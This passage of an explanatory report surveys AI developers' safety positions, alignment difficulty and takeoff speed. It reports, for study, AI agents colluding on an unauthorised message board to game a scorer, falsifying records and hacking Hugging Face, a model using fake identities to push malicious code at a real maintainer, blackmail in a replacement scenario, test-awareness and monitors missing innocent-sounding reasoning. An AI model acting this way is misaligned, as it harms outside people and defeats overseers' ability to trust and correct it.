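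The companies have offered little support for the safety explanation. The clearest support is DeepSeek's point about letting outsiders inspect its models, and it appeared only in December 2026. When Liang defended openness in 2024, he gave other reasons. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes him as saying that closed models can't stop others from catching up, and that openness is "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" and gives a company soft power. He also thought engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, which helps with hiring. After Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, Justin Wong, an engineer there, wrote more frankly that the company wanted to make a name for itself, get free help from outside developers, and hold its own work to a higher technical standard.

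The chip shortage fits this commercial explanation well. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and, a month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A company that is behind and can't buy enough chips to serve users worldwide can still gain them by letting them run its models on their own machines. DeepSeek earns nothing when a business does this, but ChinaTalk reports that its largest source of revenue is business customers who pay to use the models on its servers. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a free model that runs on its cloud. In 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its strongest model, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought openness was what made AI safe.

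Beijing also benefits from open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve foreigners' opinion of China. The state-run Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) boasts that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a larger share than American models, and that developers have built over 113,000 variants of Qwen. But these benefits don't show that Beijing ordered companies to release open models. *China's AI Landscape*, a study of China's registry of AI services, concludes that private companies, not the state, drive development.

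Each explanation predicts different behaviour in situations that may soon arise:

| If this happened | Openness is for safety | Openness is for users, talent and chips | Openness is national policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model overtook every closed one | Its developer would still publish it, unless tests found a danger | Its developer would sell access and keep the weights | Its developer would follow Beijing's wishes |
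| Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted | They would publish as much as before | They would publish less | They would publish as much as before |
| Tests showed that a model could help make a weapon | Its developer would hold it back and publish the evidence | Its developer would hold it back if publishing might cost it customers | Its developer would wait for regulators |

Outsiders would learn very little about individual companies from a ban on open weights, because every company in China would have to obey it. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were already warning in July 2026 that Beijing's attitude might change. China introduced export controls on AI that autumn, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

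On present evidence, commercial need best explains Moonshot's and Alibaba's openness. DeepSeek is harder to classify. Liang seems to value openness for its own sake and, in ChinaTalk's view, assumes that even AGI will be open. His interviews are evidence that he believes in open science, but not that he thinks it prevents disasters.

### Replies to the American calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, he also asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese readers therefore saw a single proposal under which China would both slow down and lose access to hardware. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition"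 would only hamper global governance of AI.

Global Times interviewed analysts who thought Anthropic's motives were commercial. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion from investors, and the company was still signing enormous contracts for computing power. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that strict tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can easily afford them. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) also cites Chinese experts who say that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who reject one both want to contain China.

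Some of this criticism is fair. Amodei says openly that he wants the United States to stay ahead. David Sacks made the same complaint about regulatory capture in Washington, so it isn't unique to China. The charge that American companies would never slow themselves down is now weaker, because by December both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed internal development. Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

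*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a forum in Hong Kong where Chinese researchers gave more considered answers. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, pointed out that the companies building a model may not know in advance when it will cross the limits they set. In that case, regulators can't single out the dangerous systems in time, which strengthens the case for slowing all frontier models.

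Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. But aviation regulators must certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers. If governments held AI to that standard, they might delay new models for longer than Amodei has proposed.

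These answers came from officials, state media and academics, so they can't be taken as the views of Liang, Yang or Wu. The companies' conduct that autumn was less defiant than the official line. Zhipu released a model in stages, Moonshot limited help with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek adopted a procedure for withholding a model. These measures all affect how a finished model reaches the public and don't limit how fast the companies train the next one.

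## How hard is it to make AI do what people intend?

DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to release models more cautiously, but this protects people only if developers can train a model to behave well and tell how it will behave in use. The companies disagree about how hard that is, and much else in their plans depends on the answer. If alignment is easy, the main danger is what people do with AI, and Zuckerberg is right to worry most about who controls it. But even the most careful company may build an AI that nobody controls if alignment is very hard.

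### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic thought making AI do what people intend could be anything from very easy to impossible, and described three scenarios along that range.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely good enough, so a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with structural risks |
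| Intermediate | A catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people, or choose its values | Gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster, and sound the alarm |

At the easier end of the intermediate scenario, Anthropic expected to succeed by gradually improving existing techniques such as Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they like. At the harder end, it thought the best hope was to understand how models work inside. It also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world would halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

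Anthropic warned that the worst scenario might look just like the best one until somebody built a very powerful system. A long run of well-behaved models is therefore weaker evidence of future safety than it seems.

Zuckerberg comes closest to the optimistic view, since he thinks companies whose assistants have won the trust of billions must have solved alignment. Amodei is in the middle. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Extra time would help that much only if alignment is hard but solvable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is somewhat more pessimistic than Amodei.

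Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect current methods to fail, but they don't think alignment is impossible in principle. Their view matches the near-pessimistic scenario, for which Anthropic suggested a halt. Anthropic and two of its harshest critics therefore roughly agree on what to do if alignment is that hard, but they disagree about whether it is.

### Why the pessimists expect failure

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody chooses the motives an AI develops in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and many different motives could produce the same good scores. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured people who had descendants and so gave people a taste for sugar and sex. The difference between wanting those things and wanting descendants mattered little until people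 invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

A model could have motives its developers didn't intend without anyone noticing until the model can do things it couldn't do in training. A superintelligence could do many such things. Whatever it wanted, it could probably get more of it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so people would be in its way. Its developers would then have no chance to learn from the mistake.

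This argument is weakest where it moves from odd motives to catastrophe. An AI can be safe without sharing every human value. It might be enough that it firmly refuses to deceive people or resist correction, however strange its other motives. And developers, unlike evolution, can look inside a model, test it millions of times and retrain it. Pessimists can reply that no test gives a model a real chance to take over, so developers have to guess from harmless situations how it would act in the dangerous one. Much of the dispute is therefore about generalisation, meaning whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to very different ones.

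### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He separates goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned model tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and when instructions conflict, it follows those from whoever has priority. A value-aligned model follows general principles, so it acts reasonably even when its instructions are unclear or someone is trying to trick it. Customers will pay for goal alignment because they want their tasks done. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and he wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they think anyone is watching.

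Developers train values in two main ways. One is to reward good behaviour. While the model practises tasks, another AI usually judges its actions against written principles, and the reward depends partly on that judgement. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

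The other way is to give the model a good character from the start. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can add texts that encourage good behaviour or steer the model towards the better characters it has read about. But later they train it to achieve very hard objectives. If honest reasoning leads a model to give up and slightly dishonest reasoning leads it to succeed, training will reward the dishonest reasoning. The model may still produce principled-sounding thoughts, but use them to justify whatever gets the task done. Pachocki called this reasoning in a motivated way, and thought it had probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

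Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on checking the results. Its main tool is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, to avoid the kind of concealment that Google measured in its small training run. Pachocki reports that the tool is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs, which developers often have to supervise.
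- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Newer models are much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

He hopes to add monitors that read a network's internal activity directly. But nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he doubts that anyone will soon develop one without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore plans to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, considers the essay an excellent warning but objects that an AI able to do alignment research looks much like one able to improve itself, so OpenAI is moving closer to the danger in order to find a way to address it.

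Pachocki's essay is stronger evidence than most company statements because he admits in it that OpenAI's main way of checking its models is getting weaker, and that no company has solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also claims that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which he had more to gain from saying. British researchers later tested both models.

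### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The Hugging Face break-in is one of the best-documented cases of misaligned AI. OpenAI wrote a 37-page report on it, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The independent analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was based on six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning (Greenblatt, 2026, in a summary with the same title).

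During a cybersecurity test, one of the agents decided that it couldn't complete its task honestly and set up an unauthorised message board. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used it to help one another cheat. They found a general method within hours, then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would otherwise fail them. Some ended their own runs to get the others information about the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked.

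More than 7% of the transcripts contained records an agent had deliberately falsified, although the ones the investigators saw were trial runs and easy to notice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype the company never intended to release.

In the HuggingFace hack, AI agents conspired, tampered with evidence and sacrificed themselves for the group, all for the sake of a test score and without being asked to. Pessimists can say they expected this. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible.

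Optimists can find support in the same transcripts. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also wrote down their reasons plainly enough for three outsiders to reconstruct much of the story within days. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader quoted a passage saying that one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. On the optimistic view, OpenAI rewarded test scores too heavily and can correct that. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, so the problem lasted longer than a week. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies.

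The incident should persuade almost anyone to give up the optimistic scenario, in which existing techniques are largely good enough. It is much weaker evidence on whether alignment is merely hard or beyond current methods. A reader might give the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and think such an incident had a 5%, 50% and 80% chance of happening in each. After the incident, the probabilities of the three scenarios should be about 2%, 64% and 34%. These inputs are invented, but any plausible ones would make the optimistic scenario much less likely.

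Amodei thought the damage was small only because the agents weren't more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. The investigation can't show how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded both questions.

### The British test

Less than two weeks later, a Claude model attacked strangers during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The test used simulated computer networks, but the institute had deliberately left the real internet connected and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models took 19 forbidden actions on the internet across 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them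 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's forbidden actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a piece of public software offered a way into its target. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model continued. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real harm.

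The test had faults. In some exercises the instructions prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried it anyway in seven of ten such runs. Mythos 5 had also described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the maintainer were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers didn't yet know how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. If it sincerely believed this, it made a factual mistake, which is much less worrying than knowingly attacking a stranger.

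In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question by replaying the run without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

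With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model could reach the right conclusion when somebody asked, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they saw supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability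 is a poor explanation too.

This closely fits Pachocki's account of motivated reasoning. The researchers suspect that training favoured completing the task, but their evidence is indirect because they couldn't see how Anthropic trained the model.

It gives developers another reason to worry about monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. A monitor looks for bad intentions, but a model that has convinced itself that no real people are involved doesn't express any. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident for this reason.

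Six of the seven models in the replays, including Mythos 5 but not Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

For pessimists, this is strong evidence that a model can learn what people want without adopting the same goals. Optimists can reply that the model can already judge correctly, so developers only have to make it act on that judgement, which may be easier than teaching the judgement from scratch. The finding should most change the minds of people who take a model's good answers about ethics as evidence of good values, because Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and attacked anyway.

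### Do newer models behave better?

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Company | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
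|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

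Anthropic's attack rate fell almost to zero after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's rose with each model. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, since the model held back mostly because an attack seemed impractical. GPT-6 Astra, which Pachocki had called significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked more than four times as often as Sol. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, against 24% for Sol, and a model may act differently when it thinks its situation is real. Even so, Astra's attacks broke its instructions, and Mythos 5's case shows that it can be convenient for a model to decide that its victims are simulated.

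Anthropic's improvement is the best recent news for optimists. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but UK AISI can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's later models considered this much more often.

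At least part of the improvement appears to be real. If a model never attacks when it recognises a test, its measured attack rate is its true rate multiplied by the share of runs in which it doesn't recognise the test. If recognition alone explained the drop from Mythos 5's 60% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, the newer model would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. If it did so in 90% of runs, its true rate would be 3%, still far below 60%. But nobody knows how often it recognises the test, because models can do so without writing it down.

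Researchers had run into the same problem a year earlier. In June 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model did so in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But they also found that models were often aware of being tested, and that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking.

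Progress from one generation of models to the next has also been uneven. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four frontier models. In a later test, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do so.

Optimists can also point out that serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found four, all of which the company already knew about. This is useful evidence that no worse break-in went unnoticed, but four in 481 million greatly understates the danger, because in most of those transcripts Claude probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anybody. Mythos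 5 had both in the British test, and went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs.

Optimists take falling rates of misbehaviour in tests as a sign that training works, while pessimists suspect that models are learning to behave well when they are being tested. A good result on a test that the model can recognise fits both views, so it should no longer persuade many people to switch sides. Low rates of misbehaviour in situations that models believe are real would be much better evidence for the optimists.

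### Which plans can cope with hard alignment?

If alignment is hard but solvable, Google DeepMind's plan works best, at least for a while. Its second line of defence doesn't depend on the model being aligned, and strict limits on access would have stopped Mythos 5 whatever it believed about the maintainer. Monitoring is less reliable if a model's reasoning sounds innocent, and safety cases are weaker if models recognise the tests they are based on.

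Anthropic designed its research for the intermediate scenario, so hard alignment doesn't refute its plan. However, Anthropic wanted to set an example for other companies, and one of its own models did worst in the British test. Being careful wasn't enough to prevent that, and a race to the top can only spread methods that work. Anthropic's later models seem to have improved, and if the improvement is real, the company has methods to offer its rivals.

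OpenAI's gradual releases still help as long as failures stay small and visible. Its hope of using an automated researcher to solve alignment is more doubtful, because a model that distorts its reasoning to finish a task might do the same when asked to show that its successor is safe. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also expect AI to do much of their safety research, so they face the same problem.

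Open distribution is a poor safeguard against misalignment, because nobody can recall a misaligned model after publishing its weights. Zuckerberg also expects many AI systems to keep one another in check, but the agents in OpenAI's test mostly helped one another cheat, even though they had separate tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded instead from the break-in that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). But defenders need AI they can trust, and they may not have it if alignment is hard.

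Musk's plan depends most on alignment, because he expects people to lose control and relies on the AI's values to protect them. Mythos 5's bad arguments are a warning for him in particular, because pressure to finish ordinary tasks can apparently make a model worse at seeking the truth, even when nobody is asking it to be polite. The Chinese developers' pre-release checks offer little protection against a model that behaves well only while somebody is checking.

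If current methods can't align a superintelligence, none of these plans leads to a safe one, because they all end with somebody building it. Anthropic's 2023 essay called for stopping development in that case, but warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot".

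## How fast will AI improve once it does AI research?

Anthropic advises stopping if alignment proves too hard, but this advice is useful only if somebody spots the signs in time. The faster AI improves, the less time they would have to do so. If AI went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a year, even a careful company would have little time to correct its mistakes.

People used to argue about takeoff speed mainly from theory. In autumn 2026, METR and OpenAI published measurements from inside companies where AI already does much of the research. These measurements are good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up.

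### How the loop works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks recursive self-improvement into three steps:

1. Better AI does more and better research work.
2. That work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces better AI, and the loop starts again.

AI can help build better AI without progress speeding up, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the loss of easy ideas slows it down.

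Suppose AI software takes 12 months to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. After three years it will have doubled about four times, compared with three at a steady pace, so an observer might not notice much difference. But it will double three more times in the fourth year, and the total will reach ten by the middle of the fifth. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, efficiency will double fewer than four times over five years.

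Experiments can also limit the pace. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, half of it thinking and coding and half of it waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half weeks, and speeding up that work even more can't bring the total below five.

Researchers can partly get around this limit by choosing better experiments, a skill they call research taste. The forum post *Tastybench* argues that taste matters so much because it lets researchers learn more from the same computing power.

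If AI also needed only half as many experiments to reach the same result, the experiments in the ten-week example would take two and a half weeks, and the whole project would take three.

Models are still worse than people at some judgements about research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test had only 92 pairs of proposals, and picking the better proposal isn't the same skill as choosing the next experiment. Even so, the result raises the possibility that AI will speed up work on capabilities, where experiments give clear results, more than work on safety.

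### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

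METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

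The estimate is fragile. It falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't check those models or most of METR's best evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

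METR's finding is still worth taking seriously, because its staff saw the redacted evidence and many of them had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A doubling may also mean that AI helps researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

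- Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done.
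- Ideas are also getting harder to find, which pushes the figure up to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026) used a cruder calculation to get a lower bound, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

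METR found no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration, but it understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

Davidson takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace couldn't have doubled if a shortage of computing power for experiments made extra labour almost useless. But that shortage could still become the main obstacle later, when far more labour has to share the same chips.

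### When did Anthropic cross its own line?

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

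In early November, the company warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It mattered mainly because "not yet" sounded reassuring even though the company's own estimate was almost at the threshold. The filing deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it, although news of rapid progress may also help sell shares.

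### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

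*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI were doing three days' work for every day the company's human researchers worked. A Korean summary, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), gives the ratio as 3.1 and says OpenAI took its measurements from internal logs and records of how it allocated its chips.

Even if an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's, making the total labour 4.1 times what people supply alone, Cotra's square-root rule implies that better methods would be discovered only about twice as fast. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind its figures, because research has many bottlenecks and people still decide which ideas to pursue. Agents also compete with experiments for chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers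 were spending $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Udinmwen also reports OpenAI's November figures, which vary widely by task. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. Agents that are good at monitoring experiments and unreliable at building the systems they run on will speed up research, but they can't yet take it over.

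### The case for a slower road

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much of the evidence for fast progress and expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that such research will lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

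METR's own tests support them on that gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Choosing a research direction is also hard to check, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

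*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. A common extrapolation is that the best models can do tasks up to 26.7 hours long with 80% reliability. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. This is compatible with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent can finish nearly half of the tasks that take a person several hours and still fail one in five of the short ones.

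Some of the gap Naam describes may have other causes. Researchers tend to give better agents harder work, which holds the success rate down, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Anthropic may also be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, and it hasn't published comparable data. But agents' record in real research matters more for the question of takeoff than their benchmark scores.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that full automation was still decades away. In the same interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said that calling AI's future an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, finance, law and transport.

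The comparison fits the economy better than a research laboratory. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. OpenAI's agents did not have to be adopted by anyone before they broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption could therefore protect jobs and institutions for years but do little to prevent a loss of control inside an AI company.

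The two sides make predictions that events could test by the end of 2028:

| Who | What they predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year | People still choose the research directions in 2028 |
| Cotra | If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year | Progress stays at about twice the old rate through 2027 |
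| Erdil, in 2025 | Full automation is still decades away | AI can do nearly all human work by the end of 2028 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Capabilities rise quickly, but their effects arrive at the speed of organisations | New models transform whole industries within months |

Davidson's position is between these. Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates on its own, and thinks the world couldn't cope with that pace.

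### What changes while legislators write a law

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Anthropic thought that in 2027 AI might manage tasks that take a person weeks.

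METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Suppose a law takes 24 months to pass and come into force, and models can do 12-hour tasks when legislators start work:

| Doubling time | Growth before the law applies | Length of task by then, in 40-hour weeks |
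|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 3 weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 19 weeks |
| 3.6 months | about 100-fold | 30 weeks |

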